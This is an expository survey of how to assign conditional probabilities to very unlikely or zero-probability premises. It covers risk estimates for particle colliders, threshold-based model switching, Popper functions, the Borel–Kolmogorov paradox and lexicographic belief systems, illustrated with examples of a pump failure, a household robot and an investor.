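Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply similar reasoning to scientific estimates of very small risks. Their argument starts from the observation that a report on a possible catastrophe, X, gives its probability on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If A stands for "the argument is sound", the report supplies P(X|A), but what we want is

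P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The next premise is that unsound arguments are fairly common. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many papers have flaws that don't require retraction. An argument can go wrong in its background theory, its model of the case or its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the Earth's age because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7.

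The last premise is that a catastrophe may be much more probable if the argument is flawed than if it is sound. Suppose, as in the pump example, that a report puts the risk at 10⁻⁹, the chance of a flaw is 10⁻³, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also 10⁻³. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over 10⁻⁶, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the probability that the report's argument was sound would fall to about 0.001.

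Ord and colleagues use particle colliders as their main example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert the Earth into the same matter. An influential analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

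The safety argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth has survived similar collisions in nature, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. This supports the premise that experts overlook flaws. But the corrected estimate was lower, less than 10⁻¹² per year, so discovering a flaw doesn't have to raise the estimated risk.

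Most of the disagreement is therefore about P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, this probability would have to be below 0.15 percent. They consider that too bold an assumption to make without a substantive argument. Someone who thinks a planet-destroying accident extremely unlikely under any plausible physics could reply that the probability is far below that limit. The formula does not settle this disagreement, but it does show that the report's tiny number is not the overall probability of catastrophe. This applies even more to the figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ that a physicist gave in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

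Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. A safety case can also still be good enough if it combines independent arguments. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones growing fast enough to threaten the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before the risk became serious.

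### Changing models after a surprise

The calculations so far keep every hypothesis in play from the start. In practice, people often work with one model and look for another only when something surprising happens. Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, turns this habit into a precise rule, the Hypothesis Testing model. The agent has a list of candidate probability distributions, a weight for each, and a threshold ε. It then proceeds as follows:

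1. It adopts the candidate with the greatest weight and acts on that one alone.
2. When it learns E, it checks the probability that this candidate gave to E. If the probability is above ε, the agent updates the candidate by Bayes' rule.
3. If the probability is ε or lower, the agent returns to the full list and multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to E. It adopts the candidate with the largest product and updates that one on E.

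Suppose an investor has two models of the stock market and a threshold of 0.01 for rejecting a model. The calm model has a weight of 0.9, gives a crash a probability of 0.001 and, after a crash, gives a further fall a probability of 0.3. The fragile model has a weight of 0.1 and gives these events probabilities of 0.05 and 0.8. The investor starts with the calm model. When a crash comes, the investor rejects that model because 0.001 is below the threshold, and then multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave the crash. The product is larger for the fragile model (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005) than for the calm one (0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009), so the investor adopts the fragile model and now gives a further fall a probability of 0.8.

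An agent does not always change models when its current one fails the test. If the fragile model had given the crash a probability of only 0.005, its product would have been 0.0005 and the investor would have kept the calm model. The rule avoids the coin problem for the same reason. Under a fair-coin model, the probability of any particular sequence of thirty tosses is below almost any threshold, but the agent will readopt the model unless a rival explains the sequence better.

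The threshold is still hard to justify. With ε at 0.0005 instead of 0.01, the same investor would stay with the calm model and put the probability of a further fall at 0.3 instead of 0.8. The investor's behaviour would not reveal an exact threshold either. Ortoleva notes that the same behaviour fits any threshold between the probabilities of the most likely event that triggers a non-Bayesian change and the least likely event that does not, and adopts the smallest by convention. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) proves that the behaviour also fits a rule with no threshold at all. Under this rule, the agent considers the beliefs that make E certain and picks the one closest to its old belief, using its own measure of distance.

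The rule is also dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the agent can plan what to do after E and then reject the plan when E happens. A trader can exploit this. Before any crash, the investor will sell for 0.30 a ticket that pays 1 if the market crashes and then falls further, with a refund if there is no crash. After a crash, the investor will buy the ticket back for 0.80, losing 0.50. To profit even if there is no crash, the trader also sells the investor a bet that pays 0.40 in a crash, at the apparently fair price of 0.0004. The investor then loses 0.0004 if there is no crash and about 0.10 if there is one.

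The guaranteed loss is small because the investor considers the crash so unlikely. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) shows that this holds generally in a related setting, where an agent that almost always follows Bayes' rule is open only to small guaranteed losses. This is somewhat reassuring for an agent that cares about its average performance, but less so for someone who wants a good answer in the rare case itself, where changing their mind about the ticket cost the investor 0.50.

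Ortoleva replaces dynamic consistency with a requirement that rules out certain circular changes of belief. If learning E₁ makes the agent sure of E₂, learning E₂ makes it sure of E₃, and learning E₃ makes it sure of E₁, then it must hold the same beliefs whichever of the three it learns. This requirement allows some plans that dynamic consistency forbids, but it also restricts what the agent may believe after events with probability zero, to which dynamic consistency does not apply. When ε is zero, the agent follows Bayes' rule wherever it applies and otherwise switches to another candidate, much as an agent with lexicographic beliefs switches to a ranked fallback hypothesis.

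### Whether a rich enough prior would do

A committed Bayesian would say that the investor was wrong to act on a single model from the start. After the crash, the calm model has a probability of 0.15 and the fragile one 0.85, and averaging over both gives a 0.72 probability of a further fall. Averaging needs no threshold and gives the trader nothing to exploit. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) restates the underlying general result that any dynamically consistent agent acts like a Bayesian with some view, perhaps a mistaken one, of how its evidence arises.

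Ortoleva agrees that averaging is the standard Bayesian procedure, and presents the Hypothesis Testing model as a form of bounded rationality. Estimating every conceivable model takes a lot of work, and complicated combinations of models can fit past data too closely and predict badly. On this view, the threshold rule is a substitute for the full average that takes less work. It works best when one candidate explains the surprise much better than the others, because the average is then close to that candidate's prediction.

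The full average also has trouble with rare premises, because it depends on the prior probabilities of remote hypotheses. If the engineer had given the shared weakness a prior of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻³, M would still have had a probability of about 0.91 after all three pumps failed, and the engineer would have expected the generator to start. Hardly anyone can say whether a hypothesis they have barely considered should have a prior of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁷.

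A prior also cannot include a specific hypothesis that nobody has thought of. Kelvin could have reserved 5 percent for "some unknown source of heat", but that hypothesis implies no particular age for the Earth. A catch-all hypothesis can take probability away from the current model without providing a prediction to replace it.

When every hypothesis in the prior is false, Bayes' rule still distributes a total probability of 1 among them. Suppose three models start with equal priors and give the evidence E probabilities of 10⁻⁹, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁵. After E is observed, the first model has a probability of about 0.999, but only because it predicted E less badly than the other two. The low probability that the models together gave to E is a better warning that they may all be wrong, provided that E is something like a total number of heads, chosen in advance, and not an arbitrary sequence. Even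 a Bayesian can use a test with a threshold here to signal when to look for new hypotheses.

More data does not necessarily help. In 1966 Robert Berk showed that, as observations accumulate, a Bayesian settles on whichever available model has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. By the chain rule for that divergence, errors under a rare condition contribute very little to the total. The model that fits ordinary data best can therefore be the worst of the candidates when a rare premise holds.

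*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) gives an example in which three wrong models are equally close to the truth. Three outcomes each have a true probability of 1/3, and each model assigns 1/5 to a different outcome and 2/5 to the other two. An equal mixture of the models gives the true probabilities, but Bayes' rule does not settle on it. Each time an outcome occurs, the odds against the model that gave it 1/5 double. After 3,000 observations, the outcome counts typically differ by dozens, so nearly all the probability goes to one wrong model.

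Bervoets and colleagues prove that an agent can do better by moving only part of the way towards the Bayesian answer after each observation, in steps that shrink at a suitable rate. Its predictions approach the best mixture of its models, which in this case is the truth. The example shows that following Bayes' rule with a poor set of hypotheses can be worse than departing from it. It doesn't refute the case for a rich prior, because a Bayesian could get the same result by including the mixtures as hypotheses from the start. But the theorem relies on an endless run of observations, and a rare premise may come true only once.

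### Two questions about the same premise

Someone might want either of two probabilities from the pump example. P(A|E, M), the probability that the generator starts if all the pumps have failed and M is correct, is 0.99. P(A|E), the probability the engineer should assign to the generator starting on learning that all the pumps have failed, is about 0.50. The two are easy to confuse because software that implements M will usually return 0.99 for either.

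An engineer who has just found three dead pumps needs P(A|E), and so does one writing instructions for that emergency. The same reasoning explains why an AI predictor asked about a strange circumstance may infer a strange cause, and why an agent that imagines taking an action it almost never takes may conclude that a cosmic ray has damaged its hardware.

P(A|E, M) is the right quantity for testing M. Jaynes, for example, had to work out what pure chance implied about Stewart's score before he could compare chance with the alternatives. P(A|E, M) is also the right quantity when the cause of E is known and unrelated to whether M is true. If the engineer switches off all three pumps for a drill, the shutdown isn't evidence that they share a weakness. The probability of M stays at 0.999, and the engineer should expect the generator to start.

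Sometimes the two quantities are equal, because the rival models agree about A. How quickly the plant heats up after the pumps stop may depend only on the flow of heat, which M and R describe in the same way. The engineer can then rely on M's prediction of the heating rate, even though the failure of all three pumps has made M very improbable.

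## Popper functions and conditions of probability zero

Bayes' rule could move the engineer's belief from M to R only because R started with a probability above zero. The household robot that is certain the key is in the drawer gives every alternative probability zero, and multiplying and rescaling can't change a zero. Its probabilities conditional on the drawer being empty have to come from something like a Popper function, which treats unconditional probability as a special case of P(A|B).

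### The axioms

Halpern, in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives three axioms. A proposition is a set of possible worlds, and some propositions serve as conditions. If U and X are conditions, then:

1. P(U|U) = 1.
2. P(V₁ or V₂|U) = P(V₁|U) + P(V₂|U) if V₁ and V₂ cannot both be true.
3. P(V|U) = P(V|X) × P(X|U) if V lies within X and X lies within U.

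The probabilities under any single condition therefore behave like an ordinary distribution. Axiom 3 links the distributions that belong to different conditions. For example, the chance that a card drawn from a full pack is the ace of spades (1/52) must equal the chance that an ace is the ace of spades (1/4) times the chance of drawing an ace (1/13). The ratio formula is the special case of axiom 3 where U is the set of all worlds, X is B and V is "A and B". When P(B) is above zero, dividing by it gives the usual fraction.

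Halpern calls the result a Popper space if the conditions meet three further requirements. Every condition must be a proposition to which the function assigns probabilities. Any proposition weaker than a condition must also be a condition, so a robot that can suppose the key was stolen can also suppose that it was stolen or is on the shelf. If V has a positive probability given U, then "U and V" must be a condition, as it would be for ordinary probabilities. The impossible proposition is never a condition, but every other proposition may be one, including those with probability zero.

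According to Halpern, Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti were the first to formally treat conditional probability as the basic notion, although the idea goes back at least to John Maynard Keynes. The three axioms are essentially those of Alfréd Rényi, and Bas van Fraassen defined Popper functions in roughly their present form in 1976.

These theories had different purposes, as Easwaran explains. Popper wanted the laws of logic to follow from the laws of probability, so his axioms leave "and" and "not" uninterpreted, and he derives the usual rules for them as theorems. Rényi wanted to justify the common statistical practice of starting from an "improper" distribution, whose total is infinite, and obtaining a proper one by conditioning on data. His later theory excludes conditions of probability zero. De Finetti wanted to allow cases such as a lottery in which every whole number has the same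 chance of being drawn.

Popper functions exist on every sample space, as *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) notes. Lester Dubins proved in 1975 that any ordinary probability function can be extended to a Popper function that covers every non-empty condition. But for large infinite spaces, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that such a function exists without showing how to construct it.

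### What the axioms leave open

The robot's three worlds are the drawer (w1), the shelf (w2) and theft (w3), with P(w1) = 1. They form seven non-empty sets, each of which can be a condition. Given any set that contains w1, axiom 3 forces w1 to keep a probability of 1. Given only w2 or only w3, axiom 1 assigns that world a probability of 1. The one remaining condition is "shelf or stolen", which means the drawer is empty. If s is the probability of the shelf given this condition, axiom 3 requires only that 0 = s × 0, which constrains s no more than the ratio formula did. The robot can therefore divide its belief between shelf and theft 0.7 to 0.3 or 0.1 to 0.9, and have a valid Popper function either way.

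The axioms become more useful when there are more possibilities. Suppose the thief could be a burglar or a lodger. If the robot gives theft a probability of 0.3 given an empty drawer, and gives the burglar a probability of 0.5 given theft, it must give the burglar a probability of 0.15 given an empty drawer. If it answers 0.25, at least one of the three answers has to change, even though all three concern events to which it gives probability zero. The axioms can therefore expose inconsistent answers about zero-probability premises, but consistent answers may still be wrong.

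Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, shows how little the rest of a model constrains these answers. Any two Popper functions P and Q that cover the same propositions can be combined into a third Popper function, R, which copies P under every condition to which P gives a positive probability and copies Q under all the others. R satisfies axiom 3 for V within X within U. If P gives X and U both positive probability or both zero, all the terms come from the same function, which already satisfies the axiom. If only U has positive probability, then P(V|U) and P(X|U) are both zero, so the axiom holds whatever the value of Q(V|X).

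P could be an excellent model of household objects, and Q could put every missing key on the Moon. Their combination would satisfy all the axioms and match P whenever the condition has positive probability under P. But if an empty drawer has probability zero under P, the combination would send the robot to the Moon when the drawer turned out to be empty. Neither ordinary data nor a check for coherence will reveal this error, though an enormous amount of ordinary data could in principle reveal it if the empty drawer had a tiny positive probability.

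The robot faces a further difficulty if it became certain by conditioning on a mistaken observation, such as taking a shiny bottle opener in the drawer for the key. If it then also conditions on "the key is not in the drawer", it is conditioning on a contradiction. Popper's own system gives every proposition a probability of 1 in this case, which is useless. Easwaran points out that no other account of conditional probability he knows of does better.

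One remedy, based on Isaac Levi's work, is for the robot to keep its original conditional probabilities and compute its current beliefs from whatever it now accepts as evidence. It could then withdraw the mistaken observation and condition on the rest. But the Popper function does not determine which observation was mistaken.

### Hájek's case for conditional probability as the basic notion

Popper functions may look like an elaborate repair for a rare defect in the ratio formula. Hájek argues that the defect is everywhere. His Four Horn theorem concerns any agent whose probabilities range over uncountably many possibilities, meaning too many to put in a list, such as the points of an interval. It shows that at least one of the following is true of uncountably many propositions:

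- the agent gives them probability zero;
- the agent gives them infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n;
- the agent gives them only a vague probability, such as "somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75";
- the agent gives them no probability at all.

The proof begins with the fact that, among mutually exclusive outcomes, only countably many can have a positive, non-infinitesimal probability. If there are uncountably many outcomes, uncountably many of them must therefore have zero, infinitesimal or missing probabilities. Three countable groups together are still countable, so at least one of these three groups is uncountable.

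Hájek represents an agent with vague probabilities by a set of precise probability functions. Two of these functions must disagree about some proposition D, and therefore also about "not D". Uncountably many propositions are incompatible with one of these two propositions, say D. If the two functions agree about such a proposition A, they must disagree about "D or A", because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of D and A. So for each such A, either A or "D or A" has a vague probability, which means that uncountably many propositions have vague probabilities.

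Hájek then argues that each case includes clear conditional probabilities that the ratio formula cannot supply. The standard example for probability zero is the dart that lands on 1/4 or 3/4. Hájek objects to using an infinitesimal probability there instead, because nobody can specify which infinitesimal they mean. A voter may have only a vague probability that the Democrats will win the next election, but still be sure that a fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads given that they win. We can also say that a fair coin will land heads with probability 1/2 if Joe tosses it, without having any probability that he will toss it. Quantum mechanics likewise gives the probability of a result given that a physicist makes a certain measurement, but not the probability that the physicist will make it.

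Hájek concludes that we should define unconditional probability in terms of conditional probability. P(A) is then the probability of A given a necessary truth. This definition always works, whereas the reverse definition fails in all the cases above.

Easwaran accepts only part of this argument. In the vague case, Easwaran applies the ratio formula to each precise function in the voter's set, and if they all give 1/2, the conditional probability is 1/2. Hájek replies that this adds something to the ratio formula, and that deciding which functions belong in the set already requires judgements about conditional probability. Easwaran treats most missing probabilities as vague, or as belonging to propositions the agent has not considered. A physicist's choice of measurement may instead be part of the background that determines which probability function applies, like the design of a casino's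 roulette wheel, rather than a condition.

The remaining case is probability zero, which Easwaran considers Hájek's strongest, although Hájek puts less weight on it. This case arises even for finite minds, because they can consider infinitely many possibilities. A scientist can ask whether a quantity exceeds any given fraction, and the answers to all such questions together would pick out a single real number from uncountably many. So both philosophers think that we need some conditional probabilities that the ratio formula cannot provide, but it is harder to say what those probabilities are.

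### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

Suppose a meteorite hits a perfectly spherical planet at a random point, with each region's chance of being hit proportional to its area. If it lands on the great circle formed by the Greenwich meridian and its continuation on the far side, how likely is it to have landed within 30° of the equator? The circle has no area, so the premise that the meteorite landed on it has probability zero.

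One approach is to spread the probability evenly along the circle. The circle crosses the equator twice, and at each crossing an arc of 60° lies within 30° of the equator. Together the arcs cover 120° of the circle's 360°, so the probability is 1/3.

The other answer treats the premise as information about longitude. The planet looks the same from every longitude, so learning the meteorite's longitude should tell us nothing about its latitude, and the probability should equal the share of the planet's surface that lies within 30° of the equator. A circle of latitude φ has a length proportional to cos φ, so this share is

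½ × ∫ cos φ dφ from −30° to 30° = ½ × (sin 30° − sin(−30°)) = 1/2

The two methods disagree in every band of latitude:

| Distance from the equator | Even spread along the circle | Circle as a line of longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 30° | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 30° to 60° | 0.333 | 0.366 |
| More than 60° | 0.333 | 0.134 |

The disagreement comes from two ways of thickening the circle. The region between two nearby lines of longitude is a wedge, which is half as wide at 60° north as at the equator. Half its area lies within 30° of the equator, however thin it is. A strip that extends the same distance on each side of the circle has a constant width, and as it becomes thinner, the share of its area within 30° of the equator approaches 1/3.

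With real measurements, the premise would have a positive probability, so the ratio formula would give an answer. If an instrument reports the meteorite's longitude to the nearest thousandth of a degree, the answer is 1/2. If it reports that the meteorite landed within ten metres of the great circle, the answer is almost exactly 1/3. The paradox arises because "it landed on the circle" could stand for either report.

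Easwaran mentions a version of the problem without spheres, using two independent quantities, X and Y, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose they are the errors of two gauges, and we learn that the errors are equal. The probability that they are larger than 1 in size is 0.16 if we express this as X − Y = 0, but 0.37 if we express it as X/Y = 1. A ratio close to 1 allows a wider gap between large errors than between small ones, so conditioning on the ratio gives large errors more weight.

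### Conditioning relative to a partition

Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms are still standard, concluded that it makes no sense to condition on an isolated hypothesis B of probability zero. In his theory, one conditions on B as a member of a partition, which is a set of mutually exclusive alternatives that cover every possibility. The weighted average of the conditional probabilities over any part of the partition must reproduce the ordinary probabilities.

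This requirement explains the two answers. If every line of longitude gave a probability of 1/3, the average over all longitudes would also be 1/3, but half the surface is within 30° of the equator. So relative to the partition into longitudes, the answer must be 1/2. A different map could treat the great circle as its equator and divide the planet into circles parallel to it. An even spread along each of these circles averages out correctly, so relative to this partition the answer is 1/3. On a third map, the poles lie where the great circle crosses the real equator. The great circle is then a line of longitude again, but its points within 30° of the real equator are now near the poles, so their probability is only 0.134.

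Easwaran favours this approach and thinks the context usually supplies the partition, such as the possible results of an experiment or the actions available in a decision. He compares the paradox with a puzzle about three prisoners, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names prisoner 1. Prisoner 3 wrongly concludes that his chance of survival has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, because two candidates remain. "Prisoner 1 will die" and "prisoner 2 will die" do not form a partition, since both may be true. The relevant alternatives are the guard's two possible answers. The guard was certain to name prisoner 1 if prisoner 2 is the survivor, but had a 1/2 chance of doing so if prisoner 3 is. Prisoner 3's chance is therefore (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1), which is still 1/3.

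Even when the partition is clear, Kolmogorov's requirement does not determine the answer for any single line of longitude, because changing the probabilities on one line, or on any set of lines with a total probability of zero, leaves every average the same. For the planet, we can also require that probabilities change smoothly from one longitude to the next, which makes the answer 1/2. The robot's partition has only two alternatives, "in the drawer" and "not in the drawer", so we cannot use smoothness to choose an answer. Since "not in the drawer" has probability zero, Kolmogorov's theory permits every split between shelf and theft, just as the Popper axioms do.

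### The cost of a single answer

A Popper function assigns the same value to P(A|B) whichever partition B comes from. Easwaran argues that this leads to violations of a principle called conglomerability, which requires the probability of A to lie between its lowest and highest probabilities given the members of a partition. For example, if you will think A is 1/3 likely whichever report you receive, you should think it is 1/3 likely now.

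A Popper function that spreads probability evenly along every great circle violates this principle. An agent who uses it starts with a probability of 1/2 that the meteorite fell within 30° of the equator, and knows that learning any longitude will lower this to 1/3. A trader can sell the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the meteorite fell in that region for 0.50, then buy it back for 0.33 once the longitude is known, so the agent is certain to lose about 0.17.

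De Finetti's lottery over the whole numbers raises the same problem. Every number is equally likely, so each must have probability zero, and the probability of drawing an even number should be 1/2. Suppose we sort the numbers into groups of three, each with one odd number and two even ones: {1, 0, 2}, {3, 4, 6}, {5, 8, 10} and so on. Every number appears in exactly one group. Given any group, the probability of an even number is 2/3, so an agent who is about to learn the group can be sure that its confidence in "even" will rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

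The lottery violates countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive outcomes must add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Bruce Hill and David Lane proved in 1985 that when the possibilities can be listed, conglomerability holds if and only if countable additivity does. In larger spaces, conglomerability still fails for some partitions even when Popper functions are required to be countably additive.

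Easwaran therefore thinks we must either make conditional probability depend on a partition as well as a condition, or keep a single value for each condition and accept agents who know in advance which way their evidence will change their probabilities. Neither choice is incoherent. Someone who cares little about guaranteed betting losses may prefer the single value, especially since a person who learns B often learns nothing about a partition. But the meteorite example favours the first option, Kolmogorov's, because the right answer depended on which instrument produced the report.

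### How far symmetry can help

When the axioms leave the answer open, symmetry can suggest one, such as 1/2 for the dart that landed on 1/4 or 3/4. Myrvold shows that this answer also involves a choice. Let X be the dart's position and Y its square root. "X is 1/4 or 3/4" is then the same premise as "Y is 1/2 or 0.866", but Y is about 1.73 times as likely to fall in a short interval around 0.866 as in an equally short one around 1/2. Someone who thinks in terms of Y might therefore give the larger value a probability of 0.63.

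We can require any two points to be equally likely, whatever the distribution. The two descriptions then agree, but the rule gives strange results in other cases. Suppose a quantity almost always falls very close to 1/2. Given that it is exactly 1/2 or exactly 9/10, the rule still makes the two values equally likely.

Symmetries can also conflict. Myrvold discusses Cian Dorr's example of an eternal coin, a fair coin tossed every day through an infinite past and an infinite future. Let "Past" mean that it landed heads every day before today, and "Future" that it will land heads every day after today. Both have probability zero. Because the tosses are independent, the probability of heads today given Past should be 1/2.

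But no day is special, so moving everything by one day should not change any probabilities. Such a shift turns Past into "Past and heads today", and turns "heads today and Future" into Future. Suppose that either Past or Future is true, and let their probabilities on that supposition be p and f, both above zero. Let a be the probability of heads today given Past, and b the probability of heads today given Future. Because the shift leaves ratios unchanged,

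p / (b × f) = (a × p) / f

which simplifies to a × b = 1. Neither a nor b can exceed 1, so both must equal 1. An agent who supposes that a fair coin has always landed heads must then be certain that it will land heads today, even though the tosses are independent. Dorr accepts this conclusion. Myrvold thinks that it is better to leave the probability undefined than to give up either symmetry.

For some symmetries, no Popper function can respect them and also cover every non-empty condition. Pruss (2020), in *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries [corrected]*, considers functions that cover every such condition and give two parts of a condition equal probability whenever a symmetry carries one part onto the other. Pruss proves that such a function exists if and only if no non-empty set is "paradoxical". A set is paradoxical if it contains two separate parts, each of which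 can be cut into finitely many pieces and rearranged, using only the symmetries, to make the whole set. Conditional on a paradoxical set, symmetry would require each of the two parts to have probability 1, for a total of 2.

Shifts along a line never produce paradoxical sets, so a Popper function for a dart thrown at an interval can be invariant under shifts. Rotations of a sphere do produce paradoxical sets, some of them countable. Myrvold wrote in 2014 that, as far as he knew, it was an open question whether conditional probabilities on a sphere could be invariant under every rotation and defined for every measurable condition. Pruss's theorem implies that they cannot if they must also be defined for every measurable outcome.

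Removing the paradoxical sets from the list of conditions could keep the symmetry, but every finite set of points would have to be removed too. In a Popper space, anything weaker than a condition is also a condition, so removing a set means removing all its subsets, including single points. Rotations carry any point to any other, so symmetry requires removing every single point. Larger finite sets must then go as well, because if one were a condition, at least one of its points would have positive probability given that set and would have to be a condition itself. Under Popper's convention, every proposition then has probability 1 given that the meteorite hit one of two named points, including the proposition that it hit neither. The function is therefore trivial for the kind of condition that Popper functions were supposed to handle.

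### Leaving some probabilities undefined

Myrvold advises conditioning on zero-probability propositions only where the set-up provides a clear answer. In an example from Thomas Bayes, a ball is thrown onto a square table with sides of length 1 and stops at a distance x from the left edge. A second ball, thrown in the same way, has probability x of stopping to the left of the first. Any exact value of x has probability zero, but nobody disputes the answer, because we know how the second throw works for every position of the first ball. The second throw is another example of a mechanism that stays the same when something else changes.

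Myrvold argues that in other cases we lose little by leaving such probabilities undefined. Statisticians can do their usual calculations with ranges of values, which have positive probability. Laboratories record measurements to only finitely many decimal places, so no one has to condition on an exact value to use an experimental result.

This reply works well for darts, meteorites and gauges, whose exact positions and readings have probability zero only because there are so many possible ones. It is much less helpful for the robot, which can observe an empty drawer as plainly as a full one. Widening the premise would give it a positive probability only if it then included the possibility that the drawer is full. If the conditional probability is undefined, the robot has no basis for choosing between the shelf and the police. If a Popper function defines it, the robot can act, but whether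 it acts sensibly depends on whether a person or training process chose a split of 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.1 and 0.9.

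## Lexicographic beliefs as ranked fallback hypotheses

A robot that is certain the key is in the drawer needs some other opinion to fall back on if the drawer is empty. A lexicographic probability system (LPS) records that opinion in advance. It is a ranked list of probability distributions, (μ0, μ1, ...), in which a later distribution matters only where the earlier ones do not decide. The robot's list might be:

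| | Drawer | Shelf | Stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| μ1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

To condition on a premise B, the robot discards every distribution that gives B probability zero, applies the ratio formula to each of the rest and keeps them in order. P(A|B) is the probability that the first of these updated distributions gives A. If B is "the drawer is empty", the robot discards μ0, and μ1 becomes first. The shelf then has probability 0.7 and theft 0.3, so the robot searches the shelf first. If the shelf is empty too, the same rule gives theft a probability of 1. If B is "the key was not stolen", both distributions remain. The first still gives the drawer probability 1, and the second now gives the shelf probability 1.

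Conditioning on B fails only if every distribution gives B probability zero. For a robot to handle a melted key, its μ2 must give that possibility a positive probability.

The robot can also use an LPS to rank bets. It prefers the bet with the higher expected value under μ0 and compares them under μ1 only if they tie. The name "lexicographic" comes from dictionaries, which order words the same way. Suppose ticket D pays 1 if the key is in the drawer and ticket S pays 1 if it is on the shelf. Under μ0 and μ1, D has expected values (1, 0) and S has (0, 0.7), so the robot prefers D. It also prefers D and S together to D alone, because they tie at 1 under μ0 and the pair has the higher value under μ1. A robot with only μ0 would be indifferent between the pair and D alone.

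### A weaker axiom for expected utility

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) derives this way of choosing from axioms about preferences. In the standard theory, anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. One of those axioms is the Archimedean axiom. If x is better than y and y is better than z, it requires a gamble between x and z to be better than y when x is likely enough, and worse than y when x is unlikely enough.

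The robot violates this axiom. It prefers D to S, and S to nothing, so the axiom requires a small enough chance of D to be worse than S for certain. But a one-in-a-billion chance of D has expected values of (0.000000001, 0), which the robot still ranks above (0, 0.7), and the same is true of any smaller nonzero chance.

Blume and colleagues therefore keep the axiom only for options that differ in a single state of the world, such as different prizes the robot would get only if the key were on the shelf. They prove that the weakened set of axioms holds exactly when the agent's preferences come from a utility function and an LPS. The LPS never needs more distributions than there are states.

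The preferences determine μ0 completely, but not the later distributions. For example, we could replace the robot's μ1 with an equal mixture of μ0 and μ1, which gives the drawer 0.5, the shelf 0.35 and theft 0.15. The robot would make the same choices, and given an empty drawer it would still assign 0.7 to the shelf and 0.3 to theft. Lee (2012), in *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences*, warns that redundancy can be a more serious problem when agents have beliefs about one another's preferences. One set of preferences then has uncountably many representations, and it becomes less appealing to read an LPS as a set of beliefs conditional on zero-probability events.

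With one further axiom, which makes the agent's ranking of prizes the same in every state, each state must have a positive probability somewhere in the list. The agent then gains two things that the standard theory does not guarantee:

- It has conditional probabilities for every premise that is true in at least one state, and these match the choices it would make under that premise.
- It never chooses a weakly dominated act, meaning one for which some alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

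For example, suppose the robot can write down a locksmith's number without any downside, and the number is useful only if the key has been stolen. With μ0 alone, the robot would be indifferent, but with the full list it writes the number down because μ1 breaks the tie.

### One hypothesis after another

Halpern suggests reading the list as a sequence of hypotheses about how the world works. The agent starts with the first hypothesis and drops it only if it observes something that has probability zero under that hypothesis. It then uses the second hypothesis until that is ruled out in the same way. The robot's first hypothesis might be that it put the key in the drawer and nobody has touched it since. Its second might be that its memory is wrong or someone has moved the key.

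Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, study an updating rule of this kind. In their main example, someone tosses a coin with two edges, one of which has worn thin. There are also two marked locations where it might land. The agent's three distributions are:

- μ0: heads and tails have a probability of 1/2 each.
- μ1: the normal edge has 7/8 and the thin edge 1/8.
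- μ2: the two marked locations have 1/2 each.

Suppose the agent learns that the coin landed on the thin edge or at one of the marked locations. μ0 assigns this event probability zero, so the agent rejects μ0 and moves to μ1, which assigns it probability 1/8. Conditioning μ1 on the event makes the agent certain that the coin landed on the thin edge.

Ortoleva's Hypothesis Testing model can give a different answer, even with its threshold set to zero. Suppose the three distributions have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Multiplying each weight by the probability of the evidence gives 1/24 for μ1 and 1/6 for μ2, so the agent adopts μ2 and gives the thin edge probability zero. With a ranked list, the agent makes no such comparison and uses the earliest hypothesis that the evidence has not ruled out, however poorly it explains the evidence.

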